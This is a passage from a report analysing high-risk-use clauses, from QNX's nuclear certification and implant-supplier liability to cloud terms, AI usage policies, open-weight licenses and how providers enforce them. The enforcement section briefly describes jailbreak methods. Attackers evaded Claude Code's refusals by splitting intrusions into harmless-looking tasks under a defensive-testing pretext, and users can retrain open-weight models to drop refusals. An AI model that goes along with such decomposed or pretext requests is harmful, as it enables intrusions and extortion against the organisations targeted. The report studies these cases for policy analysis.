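The dedicator then has to verify those characteristics. The guidance lists four methods: testing the item, surveying the supplier's quality controls, inspecting the work at the supplier's premises, and checking the item's past performance. One method is rarely enough, and Westinghouse used all of them except inspection at the supplier's premises. A review team surveyed QNX's supplier. Where the supplier's development process lacked something in the nuclear standard, the standard allowed other evidence to compensate. Westinghouse also ran the equipment, with its software operating, through tests of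 heat, humidity, earthquakes and electrical interference. It did not evaluate the programming tools used to build the software, reasoning that later checks would catch any errors the tools introduced.

The NRC audited Westinghouse's records in 2010, including the survey report on QNX, and accepted the dedication on the condition that plants use the screens only for display and maintenance and verify that the system doesn't need them when it starts an automatic safety action. If a screen freezes, the controllers keep working. As the organization that dedicated the item, Westinghouse must still evaluate deviations, report defects and keep records for auditors after approval.

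The NRC's limit is also a use exclusion, but much more precise than Sun's. It came from an evaluation of one system, it distinguishes showing the reactor's state from protecting the reactor, and a regulator can enforce it against the plant.

QNX's standard licenses for running the software and for developers, however, both forbid its use without written consent where a failure could lead to death, injury or severe damage, such as in nuclear facilities and life support machines. It is unknown which version of the terms Westinghouse accepted or whether QNX consented, so the nuclear displays are not evidence of a breach. QNX probably knew about the plan and helped, because a survey of a supplier needs the supplier's cooperation. The clause may have made a serious customer talk to the supplier first, as AVEVA's clause seems intended to do.

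*Real-time graphic display utility for nuclear safety applications*, a 2006 conference paper from HF Controls, another maker of control systems, describes dedicating QNX for the same kind of display as Westinghouse's after a survey, a review of its operating history and tests. QNX has also used a softer clause. The version in Law Insider's *Common use of High Risk Applications Clause in Contracts* requires licensees with high-risk applications to test thoroughly before release, on the grounds that QNX knows little about the risks and has no control over their testing. A regulator would demand roughly the same thing anyway.

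Cost helps explain why plants use dedication. In 1995 the NRC considered a petition to let more ordinary products qualify for it. The petitioner argued that this would bring more reasonable prices and delivery times without making plants less safe. Today's definition of eligible products for power plants covers safety parts not made under the nuclear program, unless the buyer has no way to verify their critical characteristics.

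#### Aviation

Aviation regulators approve software only as part of an aircraft or its equipment. They accept an industry standard called DO-178, whose requirements increase with the harm a failure could cause. Software whose failure could bring down an airliner needs far more evidence than software for the cabin's entertainment screens. The supplier of an operating system can prepare much of this evidence, but the company seeking approval must show that the evidence fits the finished equipment.

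Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) compared the nuclear and aviation systems and found that both can permit a general digital platform in safety applications. It suggested that the NRC could adopt aviation's practices of grading requirements by consequence and using outside certifiers. The NRC has since moved in that direction. In 2022, NRC staff briefed the agency's advisers on guidance that would let certification under IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, support a dedication.

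### Who created the market for certified software?

A buyer that takes a high-risk use clause seriously can often buy a certified alternative, sometimes from the same company. QNX sells QNX OS for Safety, which is certified to the second-highest of IEC 61508's four levels. QNX's *Medical Solutions Guide* (2021) markets it for ventilators, infusion pumps and surgical robots. The company's standard license excludes the use of its ordinary software in these kinds of machines.

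Green Hills Software introduced an aviation operating system, INTEGRITY-178B, in 2000. According to Avionics Magazine, manufacturers were using Green Hills' systems, or designing them into new products, for bombers, fighters, helicopters and airliners. Lynx Software Technologies' *Certifications & Fielded Systems* lists the safety certifications of a competing system, LynxOS-178. The number in both names refers to the DO-178 standard.

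Java also has a safety-critical version, designed with certification under standards like DO-178 in mind. It leaves out or restricts features that make a program's timing and memory use hard to predict, such as automatic memory recycling, which can pause a program at a bad moment. Sun's clause addressed the same weakness, since ordinary Java doesn't guarantee when it will respond. But engineers had to learn what a suitable version would need to prove from the certification standards, because the clause stated only that Java was unsuitable.

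The products' names and sales pitches suggest that regulators created most of this demand. In a brochure for the rail industry, QNX says its certified products cut the time and cost of meeting safety standards, and calls certification with an open-source system such as Linux "almost impossible". QNX has reason to exaggerate that difficulty, but the argument would appeal only to customers who need certification.

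Buyers give a similar account. Kim, Baek and colleagues, engineers at the South Korean firm KEPCO E&C, report that regulators were taking a stronger position on the safety displays in a reactor design. The engineers concluded that they needed a display system that met IEC 61508's highest level. One option they studied used an operating system that could be certified.

The clauses may still have helped suppliers direct customers to different versions of their software. A company that sells an ordinary and a certified version wants pump makers to pay for the certified one, and a clause that rules out the ordinary version gives its sales staff a reason to insist on it. Sales correspondence would show whether this happens. A dangerous but lightly regulated industry would be a better test of whether the clauses affect what customers buy, because regulation would have less influence there. If buyers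 in such an industry also paid extra for certified software, license terms or the fear of lawsuits would be a more likely explanation.

### How lawsuits moved the suppliers of implant materials

Fear of liability can change what suppliers do. The best evidence is again an analogy from implant materials. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines what happened after the jaw-implant suits against DuPont.

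DuPont had been giving warnings like its 1967 letter since the 1950s, and other large suppliers gave similar ones. The warnings didn't keep the materials out of implants, because the suppliers' usual policy was not to withhold them. For about thirty years, suppliers regularly supplied materials for a use they had excluded.

Litigation ended that arrangement. Patients and their spouses filed 651 suits against DuPont in more than 40 states. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it over $40 million. Its total revenue from the jaw implants was a few thousand dollars. DuPont then refused to supply makers of permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which faced suits over silicone breast implants, stopped supplying them in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly for fear of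 lawsuits. Many of those that stayed demanded strong indemnities and proof that the buyer could pay.

Galasso and Luo measured the effect on new products by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990, when Vitek went bankrupt. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose own failures could have discouraged inventors. Implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others. The fall was larger for American companies than for foreign ones, which had better access to foreign materials, so falling demand from patients is unlikely to explain it. The suppliers' own patenting did not decline, since implants were a tiny part of their business.

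Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. Under the text that govinfo publishes, an injured patient can still hold a supplier liable if it also acted as the implant's manufacturer or seller, or if its material caused the harm by failing to meet the contract or agreed specifications. Otherwise, the supplier can ask the court to dismiss it from the case early. While the court considers the request, the patient generally can't demand the supplier's documents or question its staff. The patient must also normally sue the implant's manufacturer, not just the supplier. These procedures reduce the legal costs that Citron had described. However, after a final judgment, the manufacturer or the patient can ask the court to bring the supplier back into the case.

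The Act does not require a supplier to have warned against the use or excluded it. DuPont's old warnings would therefore add nothing to this defense, and a supplier that had openly sold its material for implants could also qualify. A supplier can be liable for failing to meet specifications that it published or placed in an FDA master file, but not for having known what its customer was making.

Implant patenting began to recover four to five years after the Act. Galasso and Luo present this as an illustration, not a precise estimate of the law's effect, and other changes in the industry could have contributed. Reducing the supply of devices doesn't necessarily make patients safer. Some of the lost devices would have helped patients, and Galasso and Luo estimate that losing them cost $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting any injuries avoided. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*,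 their later paper, found that lawsuits over medical devices also appear to lead companies to develop safer ones.

The analogy has a practical limit. If DuPont stopped shipping resin, an implant maker would soon have to stop production, but customers can keep using the software they already have after its supplier withdraws from the medical market. Anyone can also download a free program without saying what it is for.

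### When shifting the loss changes the choice of operating system

A clause that moves liability from the supplier to the buyer could change how the buyer behaves even if the supplier never enforces it, because the buyer has more to lose.

A pump maker can build a new model on an ordinary operating system or a certified one. Licenses and testing would cost $700,000 for the ordinary system and $1.1 million for the certified one. Over the model's life, the ordinary system has a 2 percent chance of causing an accident that costs $30 million in claims, and the certified system has a 0.5 percent chance. Without a clause, the operating system's supplier would pay half of any claims. The ordinary system's license has a high-risk use clause with an indemnity, which puts the whole loss on the pump maker, but the certified system's license has no such clause.

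| Invented figures | Ordinary system, no clause | Ordinary system, with clause | Certified system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses and testing | $700,000 | $700,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Pump maker's expected share of claims | $300,000 | $600,000 | $75,000 |
| Expected total | $1,000,000 | $1,300,000 | $1,175,000 |

The ordinary system is $175,000 cheaper without the clause, but the certified system is $125,000 cheaper with it, so a pump maker that counts its expected losses would switch. The certified system becomes cheaper once the pump maker's share of the claims for the ordinary system exceeds about 79 percent.

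The clause makes no difference if the pump maker already expected to pay for nearly all of the loss. Suppose courts would leave it with 95 percent of the loss because they apply the rule that protected DuPont as a component supplier. The ordinary system then has an expected cost of $1.27 million even without the clause, so the pump maker buys the certified one either way.

A poor company would ignore the clause for a different reason. If the pump maker has only $5 million and larger claims would bankrupt it, as they did Vitek, its expected loss on the ordinary system is $100,000 with or without the clause. That brings the ordinary system's total to $800,000, well below the price of the certified system's licenses and testing alone. Small companies with few assets may therefore respond least to a clause that shifts liability, unless the supplier requires them to carry insurance, as some material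 suppliers did.

A regulator can change the pump maker's choice without changing liability. If approval of the ordinary system required another $500,000 of testing, that system's expected total cost without a clause would rise to $1.5 million. The pump maker would then choose the certified system even if it had little money, because it would have to pay for the testing before selling any pumps.

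## What AI usage policies say about high-risk uses

Companies often use AI models through cloud accounts with Google, Microsoft or Amazon. The contracts for these accounts contain clauses very similar to Sun's high-risk clause, and AI developers add their own usage policies. A hospital that builds a tool on a model running on a cloud provider's computers may therefore have to follow both the cloud contract and the developer's policy.

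### The high-risk clause in cloud contracts

Google Cloud (2025) uses the clause as a ban. In its terms dated October 13, 2025, customers promise not to use the services for "High-Risk Activities" or let their own users do so. These are activities in which people would reasonably expect "the use or failure" of the services to kill or injure someone, or to damage property or the environment. The examples given are creating or operating nuclear facilities, air traffic control, life support systems and weaponry.

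All four examples have counterparts in Sun's 1996 contract with Microsoft. Sun's clause applied if a failure "could lead directly to" harm, whereas Google's applies only if harm is reasonably to be expected, which excludes remote possibilities. Google's clause is broader on property damage, since it covers any such damage and Sun's covered only severe damage. Google's clause is both failure-based and purpose-based because it covers "use" as well as "failure".

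Google can suspend the service immediately if a customer breaks this promise by putting it to high-risk use. When a customer violates the acceptable use policy, Google first asks for a correction and can suspend the service if the customer hasn't made it within 24 hours.

The definition has probably not changed since. Google Cloud's log of changes to its terms lists none to this definition up to June 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded a revision in September, but it concerned billing, suspension and termination (ConductAtlas, 2026). According to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, the version dated October 12, 2026 extended the ban to "AI Agents", programs that use a model to carry out tasks. Customers must also indemnify Google for breaches that involve those agents.

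Google rewrote the high-risk clause for Google Maps Platform, which supplies maps to other companies' apps. ConductAtlas (2026) prints both versions. Until June 2026 the definition listed emergency response, control of self-driving vehicles and drones, vessel navigation, aviation, air traffic control and the operation of nuclear facilities. The new definition gives weaponry as its only example. The clause became narrower in most respects, although ConductAtlas describes the change as a broadening. The old version applied if harm "could" happen. Under the new one, someone must reasonably expect the harm, injuries must be serious and environmental damage must be severe. The new version is wider mainly because it adds property damage. The old list clearly covered a firm that steers delivery drones with Google's maps, but that firm can now argue that nobody would expect its drones to injure anyone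 seriously.

Microsoft permits high-risk use under certain conditions. As of July 2026, the terms for its online services forbid use where a failure could lead to death, serious injury or severe damage, "except in accordance with the High-Risk Use section". In that section, Microsoft warns that it did not design the services for such uses, and requires customers to design every application to keep safety at a "reasonable, appropriate, and legal" level if the service stops or makes an error. A hospital might meet this requirement with a pump that returns to a safe setting when it loses its connection.

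The customer must also indemnify Microsoft against claims arising from high-risk use, including claims that Microsoft was negligent, and the contract's limits on liability do not reduce this duty. The indemnity is broader than the ban because the high-risk section covers any "physical or environmental damage" and omits the word "severe". Microsoft also states in a separate disclaimer that the services are not medical devices and do not replace professional medical judgment.

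Microsoft's high-risk section covers only uses where a failure of the service could cause harm. Harmful purposes fall under other rules, including a code of conduct for Microsoft's AI services. Microsoft generally fixes its terms for the length of a subscription, so customers may be under different versions. Google can change the terms for its main cloud platform with 30 days' notice.

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), puts its AI rules in a separate document, the AWS Responsible AI Policy. In service terms dated May 11, 2026, AWS (2026) makes customers responsible for ensuring that their use of its AI services, including other companies' models that it offers, complies with the law and with this policy. The policy requires customers who use AI for consequential decisions, such as medical diagnosis or lending, to assess the risks and arrange suitable human oversight, but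 it leaves them to work out what oversight is suitable.

#### The zombie exception

An older Amazon clause, in the terms for its video game development program Lumberyard, became famous for a joke. Amazon released Lumberyard in February 2016. MBS Plugins' *Zombie clause in AWS Legal Agreement* (2016) quotes section 57.10 of the terms, under which Lumberyard is "not intended for use with life-critical or safety-critical systems". Its examples include medical equipment, autonomous vehicles, nuclear facilities, manned spacecraft and live combat. The next sentence lifts "this restriction" if the US Centers for Disease Control certifies a widespread viral infection, transmitted by bites, that "causes human corpses to reanimate" (quoted in TechRadar's *Amazon Lumberyard's zombie clause proves it pays to read the fine print*).

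The zombie joke also makes it harder to tell whether the clause is a warning or a ban. "Not intended" is the wording of a warning, but Amazon calls the clause a restriction. The exception for a zombie outbreak also fits a ban better than a warning, because an outbreak would not make the game engine any more reliable. Fortune (2016) reported that licensees were not allowed to use the engine in such systems. Linux packagers faced a similar problem when they argued over the word "licensed" in Sun's sentence about nuclear uses.

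### Usage policies in 2024

AI developers' own policies began with different concerns. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) collected the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. Foundation models are large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. Klyman read each policy line by line, listed 127 categories of prohibited use, and recorded which categories each policy named in nearly identical words.

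Misinformation and harassment were the most commonly prohibited uses, with 26 policies banning each. Privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21. Only eight policies named medical advice, and seven named weapons. Unlike Sun's clauses, most of the common prohibitions are purpose-based, because they concern what a user is trying to produce.

Klyman counted only explicit references to weapons, so the 23 developers whose policies had none could still prohibit much of the same conduct through a general ban on illegal or violent activity. The number of prohibited uses a policy lists is also a poor measure of its strictness, because one broad sentence can forbid as much as a page of examples. Anthropic's policy listed 69, OpenAI's 46 and that of Writer, a smaller company, 14.

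Klyman also distinguishes usage policies from model cards, which developers publish alongside a model to describe its intended uses. A model card may list some uses as out of scope, but it is not a contract, so a person who ignores the list has not broken a promise. These lists are the closest AI equivalent to Sun's statement that Java was "not designed" for reactors. A usage policy is more like the promise Microsoft made to Sun, because developers make it binding through their terms of service or the model's license.

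Developers now have a legal reason to write such policies down. Klyman notes that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies to regulators and to companies that build on the models. The Act does not require them to ban any particular use or to enforce the bans they choose.

### How the policies treat the same uses

The more recent policies contain more rules about mistakes in sensitive settings. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ from those covered here. Anthropic's policy took effect on September 15, 2025, and OpenAI's on October 29, 2025. Meta attached its policy to the Llama 4 models in April 2025. Llama 4 is open-weight, so anyone can download the trained model and run it without Meta. BigScience, an international research group, released its BLOOM model in 2022 under an older kind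 of open-weight license. For Google, the table combines the cloud terms with its generative AI policy, which ConductAtlas summarizes.

| Policy | Medicine | Critical infrastructure | Weapons | Legal and financial decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Safeguard: professional review and disclosure | Ban on sabotage | Ban | Safeguard: professional review and disclosure |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Safeguard: a licensed professional or human review | Safeguard: human review | Ban | Safeguard: a licensed professional or human review |
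| Google, cloud terms and AI policy | Ban for life support; human supervision of automated decisions | Ban for nuclear facilities and air traffic control | Ban | Safeguard: human supervision |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Ban on unlicensed practice | Ban on operating it | Ban | Ban on unlicensed practice |
| BigScience, BLOOM | Ban on medical advice | No specific rule | No specific rule | Ban on some fully automated decisions |

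AI usage policies usually require human review in medicine, law and finance. Anthropic requires a qualified professional to check advice or decisions in these fields before they reach a consumer, and the business must disclose that it used AI. OpenAI forbids tailored advice that needs a license, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. In employment, healthcare, finance and law, Google forbids automated decisions that seriously harm a person's rights unless a human supervises them. Google can make exceptions to its policy, for example where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

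These rules are mainly failure-based. A clinic that uses a model to give advice about drug doses is trying to help its patients, and the danger is that the model gives the wrong dose. Sun's clause probably would not have covered such a tool, because it required direct harm and a person has to read the advice and act on it. AI policies have extended the failure-based exclusion beyond machines that act directly to include programs that give advice.

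Human review is a weaker safeguard than it may sound, because reviewers catch only the errors they notice. A doctor who approves hundreds of suggestions a day may comply with a review rule and still miss a dangerous one. Microsoft's requirement applies to the whole application, so a hospital could meet it with automatic dose limits as well as a doctor's approval.

The policies use similar terms for critical infrastructure but restrict different things. Anthropic's rule is based on purpose. It forbids helping anyone disrupt power grids, water treatment or air traffic control, but it does not forbid a grid operator from using the model to balance supply and demand, even though an error could cause a blackout. OpenAI's rule covers the grid operator too and requires a human to review high-stakes decisions. Meta's Llama policy is the strictest. It prohibits using the model to operate critical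 infrastructure, transportation technologies or heavy machinery where this presents a risk of death or injury. It also names nuclear industries and applications, so it is the closest of these policies to Sun's old list.

OpenAI's 2023 policy banned using its models to manage or operate critical infrastructure in energy, transportation and water. By October 2025, OpenAI had replaced this ban with a requirement for human review. The newer rule is more useful to a water company that wants to comply, because it describes what the company has to do instead of banning the use.

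Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all ban the use of their models for weapons. A ban makes sense when the danger is the user's purpose rather than the model's failure, because human review protects people against a model's mistakes but not against a reviewer who wants the weapon to work.

A single product can break some of these rules and satisfy others. Suppose a hospital builds a tool that reads patients' records and suggests drug doses, and a doctor checks each suggestion. The doctor's review should satisfy Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules. Meta's rule against unlicensed practice doesn't rule out the tool, since the doctor has a license. BigScience's license bans using the model to provide medical advice, with no exception for a doctor's review, so the hospital would have to argue that the doctor, not the model, gives the advice. Google Cloud would allow the tool only if no one would reasonably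 expect it to injure a patient. Microsoft would allow it if patients stayed adequately protected when it failed, but the hospital would pay for any resulting claims.

### Responsible AI Licenses

BLOOM's license is one of the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), copyright licenses that include rules about how people may use a model. It grants permission to copy, change and share the model, then lists forbidden uses. Anyone who passes on the model, or a model derived from it, must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

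An open-weight developer has no customer account to suspend, so it needs distributors to pass its use restrictions on to later users. RAIL licenses require each distributor to pass on the prohibitions themselves, whereas Sun's 1996 contract required Microsoft to pass on only a warning. If one distributor leaves the prohibitions out, later users may never learn that they exist.

Some of the bans on BigScience's list, such as those on medical advice and on fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights, mainly guard against error. Others concern the user's aims, such as the bans on harassment and on exploiting children. Some licenses in the family are called OpenRAIL, where "open" means people can reuse and share the model free of charge. They still fail criterion 6 of the Open Source Definition, because a ban on medical advice excludes a field of endeavor.

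In 2024, such restrictions seemed to be spreading. Klyman cites research showing that open-weight developers increasingly used licenses with a standard set of behavioral restrictions. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, used Meta's Llama 2 license, which has its own list of prohibited uses.

Several large developers released models without use restrictions in 2025. DeepSeek's license for its V3 model, released in December 2024, had restricted use, but a month later the company released R1 under the MIT license, a standard open source license with no such restrictions. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in April 2025 under the Apache license, which also has none, and OpenAI chose Apache for its gpt-oss models that August. Meta kept its restrictions for Llama 4, and Google kept its restrictions for Gemma 3. These examples show that developers no longer included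 restrictions as a matter of course, but measuring the trend would require counting new models and weighting them by how many people use them.

The MIT and Apache licenses disclaim warranties in general terms and don't mention reactors or life support. A nuclear plant operator that downloads R1 therefore gets broader permission than an engineer who downloaded Sun's free developer's kit in 1996. Developers probably choose these licenses partly because companies' lawyers already know them. With a list of forbidden uses, the lawyers have to check every product the company plans to build against it. A developer that wants many businesses to adopt its model has a reason to spare them that work, and it gives up little by omitting the list if it could not have detected violations anyway.

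### What breaking a rule can cost the user

Most AI terms also shift losses to users. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, studied the terms of 86 tools. They combined a venture capital firm's list of the 50 most visited AI websites with a law firm's list of products that interested its clients, which gave them 101 products after removing duplicates. They excluded one product that had shut down and 14 others, the latter mainly because they did not rely on public terms or were cloud infrastructure. Research assistants downloaded the terms between January and May 2025. At least two assistants read each set, and Newman and Sawicki resolved differences between their readings.

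In the study, the terms of 75 tools require the user to indemnify the provider, and in 64 of these a breach of the terms can trigger that duty. At about three quarters of the tools studied, a user who breaks a rule on high-risk use may therefore have to pay the provider's costs, if that rule is part of the terms. The study doesn't count how many tools restrict medical or nuclear use, because it concerns copyright and legal disputes.

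A clinic might ignore a provider's rule on professional review and send a chatbot's advice straight to patients. If an injured patient then sued the provider, the provider could demand that the clinic cover the claim. The rule would then work much like Microsoft's high-risk section, although the usage policy never mentions money. For 60 of the 75 tools, any use of the service can trigger the indemnity, so the provider might not need to prove that the clinic broke a rule.

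Newman and Sawicki found only two tools, Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot, whose terms protect users against copyright claims over what the AI produces. In most of the terms, the provider tries to rule out negligence claims against itself. Mandatory arbitration, a private alternative to court, was less common than expected. About 51 percent of the tools required it, compared with 66 percent in an earlier study of online terms in other industries.

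Few users are likely to know about any of this. Newman and Sawicki cite research in which only 0.2 percent of internet users clicked through to the terms. An indemnity can bind someone who never read it, but a safety rule can prevent an accident only if the person building the product knows about it. The sample leans toward popular public tools, though, and a hospital or bank buying AI is more likely to have a lawyer read the contract.

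### Google Cloud's work with a reactor maker

In July 2025 Google Cloud and Westinghouse, the company that had qualified the QNX operating system for nuclear safety displays, announced plans to use Google's AI tools to make the construction of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactors more efficient and to improve the operation of existing plants. Google's public terms, as updated that October, still listed "the creation or operation of nuclear facilities" as an example of what customers must not do.

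Westinghouse could argue that the definition does not cover its work, because the examples illustrate activities in which use or failure would reasonably be expected to cause harm. If the AI puts construction tasks in a poor order, engineers should notice, and the likely result is a delay, which costs money but does not damage property. On this reading, the ban does not cover much of the planning work. But the definition includes the word "creation", and planning how to build a reactor is plainly part of creating one. If Google had meant to exclude only the software that runs a finished plant, it could have written "operation" alone. The work on existing plants is harder to judge without knowing what the AI does there.

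A negotiated contract is a simpler explanation. Google Cloud's online terms do not apply to customers who have signed an "offline variant" for the same services and account. Westinghouse may have signed one that permits nuclear work, perhaps with conditions about testing and human review. Even under the online terms, the parties can sign an amendment, and an order form takes priority over the main agreement if the two conflict. This is an inference, since the contract is not public, but large customers often buy AI under negotiated contracts. Newman and Sawicki left four business products out of their sample because the companies selling them typically rely heavily on private documents.

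It is also possible that nobody changed the clause and Google doesn't object. The online terms would still protect Google, because under them a party does not give up a right by failing to exercise it. Google could announce the project, accept the fees and later invoke the ban, although a court might have little sympathy for Google after such a public partnership.

The announcement is therefore not evidence of a breach, but it shows that Google is willing to work with the nuclear industry despite its public ban. Meta openly made a similar exception in November 2024, when it gave US defense and national security agencies access to Llama even though its usage policy prohibited military use. Unlike National Semiconductor's life support policy, Google's online terms have no procedure for approving high-risk activities. A start-up that accepts these terms and plans reactor construction with the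 same tools as Westinghouse would have to argue that no one would reasonably expect its work to cause harm.

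## How AI providers enforce their usage policies

A rule against using an AI model to build weapons can have the same wording for a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers, and for an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Suppose an engineer asks a hosted model for help writing guidance software for a homemade missile. The provider may have trained the model to refuse. If it answers anyway, a classifier (a program that scores conversations for signs of misuse) may flag the exchange, and the provider can close the engineer's account.

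If the engineer downloads an open-weight model instead, the provider never sees the request and has no account to close. The model may refuse at first because of its training, but the engineer can train it further until it stops refusing. The provider then has a written rule but no way of knowing that anyone has broken it, which is almost the position Sun was in when someone installed its free Java program in a reactor control room.

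Even with a hosted model, the provider can't catch every violation. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, cite many studies in which researchers got around models' safeguards. They also give the example of a fraudulent email that looks identical to an honest one, which no filter could detect. A model that refused to write it would have to refuse ordinary business letters too.

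Failure-based rules are even harder to enforce this way. Several providers require a professional to review medical advice before it reaches a patient. A provider can see a clinic ask for a drug dose, but the request looks the same whether a doctor checks the answer or the clinic sends it straight to the patient. To find out, the provider would have to ask the clinic or audit it, as a software company would have in the 1990s.

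### What misuse reports can and can't show

Providers publish some of the violations they find. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that since February 2024, when it began public threat reporting, it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its policies. Their activities included scams, hacking and covert influence campaigns. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. Anthropic banned the accounts and built a new classifier to look for similar activity.

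In a case that Anthropic published that November, monitoring detected an attack that the model's trained refusals had failed to stop, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack about thirty organizations and got into a few of them. The attackers got past the refusals by splitting the work into small tasks that looked harmless and telling the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating, banning accounts as it identified them.

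These figures don't show what share of misuse providers detect, because nobody knows how much they miss. A rise in the number of cases could mean more misuse or better detection. "Network" isn't a fixed unit, but a total of closed accounts would be harder to interpret, since a spammer who opens a thousand accounts would count a thousand times. Closing an account doesn't stop its owner from opening another or switching to an open-weight model. Outsiders could measure detection better by deliberately breaking the rules in known ways and counting how often the provider noticed.

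The cases in these reports mostly involve people with bad intentions. A clinic that skips the doctor's review seldom looks like a criminal network, so the reports are much better evidence about purpose-based rules than about the rules derived from Sun's clause.

### A court order to keep an account closed

In April 2026 a California court ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account locked. His former girlfriend had sued the company, alleging that he used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot fed his delusions about her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Judge Harold Kahn issued the temporary restraining order on April 13. The account had to stay locked until May 6, when the court would consider a longer order, and OpenAI had to give the woman's lawyers copies of the man's chat logs.

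According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it. A safety team member reviewed the account the next day, decided the suspension was a mistake and restored it. The complaint also alleges that the logs contained the names of people he was targeting, and that OpenAI later failed to act on a notice of abuse from the woman. OpenAI says it suspended the man's account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation, a day before she sued.

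An emergency order doesn't settle whose version of events is right. If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI's software detected a problem and its staff then reversed the response, which would show that effective enforcement requires good decisions by reviewers as well as technical ability. Those decisions are difficult because a wrong suspension cuts off an innocent customer, while a wrong reinstatement may endanger someone else.

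The judge could order the lock only because OpenAI controlled the account and kept the logs. If the man had been running an open-weight model on his own computer, the court could have ordered him to stop, but the developer would have had no account to lock and no logs to hand over.

### Could a provider win in court?

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that providers could enforce most of their usage policies by suing. They noted in 2024 that providers had suspended some accounts but none had sought damages or an injunction over a violation. Some violations were obvious candidates for a lawsuit. The terms of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, prohibit harassment, yet many people used such models to make sexual images of real people without their consent. San Francisco's city attorney sued websites that did this, but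 the companies that made the models did not.

Henderson and Lemley don't think that cost explains the lack of lawsuits, since the companies are rich and lawyers might take some cases for free. They suspect that the legal claims are weak. The lack of lawsuits alone is poor evidence for that, because the people who break these rules are often anonymous, abroad or too poor to pay damages. Showing that the claims are weak therefore requires a separate legal argument.

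#### Copyright in weights and outputs

A copyright license relies on the owner's right to forbid copying. Henderson and Lemley argue that a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, may be purely functional, like a procedure, which copyright doesn't protect. Providers also generally claim no ownership of their models' outputs. If a provider owns neither the weights nor the outputs, it has no copyright in them to license, and a user who ignores its conditions doesn't infringe copyright.

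A provider could answer that people shaped the weights by choosing the training data and designing the training. The law on this is unsettled. But even a provider with a valid copyright would have the same problem Blizzard had with its players, because asking a model for a missile design isn't an act that copyright reserves to the owner. Copyright would help most against someone who redistributes the weights without permission.

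#### Contract and preemption

The provider can still argue that the user breached a contract. But contracts fall under state law, and federal copyright law preempts (overrides) state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Henderson and Lemley argue that a company shouldn't be able to use a contract to get control over copying that Congress declined to give it.

US courts disagree about when copyright law preempts contract terms that restrict use. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a license that limited a database of telephone listings to noncommercial use, even though it assumed that copyright didn't protect the listings. It reasoned that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone. In 2022, the Second Circuit held that copyright law preempted a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had broken the site's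 terms by copying its transcriptions.

A rule against building weapons is more likely to be enforceable than either of those terms. It restricts what someone does with the model, not whether they copy it, so it looks much less like a substitute for copyright. Henderson and Lemley partly accept this, since they expect rules against training competing models to be even harder to enforce than rules on responsible use.

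#### People who never agreed

A contract also binds only the people who agree to it. Someone who finds a model's output online, or downloads weights that were reposted without the license, can use them without having accepted any terms. To address this, Responsible AI Licenses require each distributor to pass the restrictions on. But if a distributor fails to do so and the weights aren't protected by copyright, the recipient hasn't agreed to the restrictions and doesn't infringe copyright by ignoring them.

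With a hosted model, far fewer users fall outside the terms, because everyone who opens an account accepts them. But the terms don't bind people who get the model's outputs from someone else. A person who copies a fraudulent email from a forum, for example, has no contractual obligation to the provider, although the law against fraud still applies.

#### What follows for each kind of model

Henderson and Lemley also doubt that two federal laws would fill the gap: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorized access to computers, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Around the time their article appeared, Microsoft sued under both laws. The defendants had used stolen customer credentials to reach OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, bypassed the safeguards and sold access to others, who made harmful images. In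 February 2025, Microsoft named four of the defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

The suit shows that a provider will go to court over misuse, but it doesn't refute Henderson and Lemley, because stealing credentials is unlawful regardless of the usage policy. A suit against a paying customer who had only broken a usage rule would be a better test, but it is uncertain whether any provider has brought one.

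Their argument matters less for hosted models because a provider can close an account without a court judgment, and the user would have to go to court to get it back. The argument is serious for open-weight models, where a lawsuit is nearly the only remedy.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. They worry that private rules discourage honest research and let companies restrict competition. California's AI Transparency Act combines legislation with private rules. It requires providers to build hidden markers into AI-generated content and to make licensees keep them working. A provider that learns that a licensee has disabled the markers must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The licensee's duty to stop comes from the statute, so it doesn't depend on whether the provider owns a copyright.

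### After the weights are downloaded

Meta's experience with Llama shows what an open-weight developer can do when it learns of a violation. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from institutions under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Llama. In a June 2024 paper, the researchers described training it to answer questions on military subjects and said it could be used for intelligence and operational decisions.

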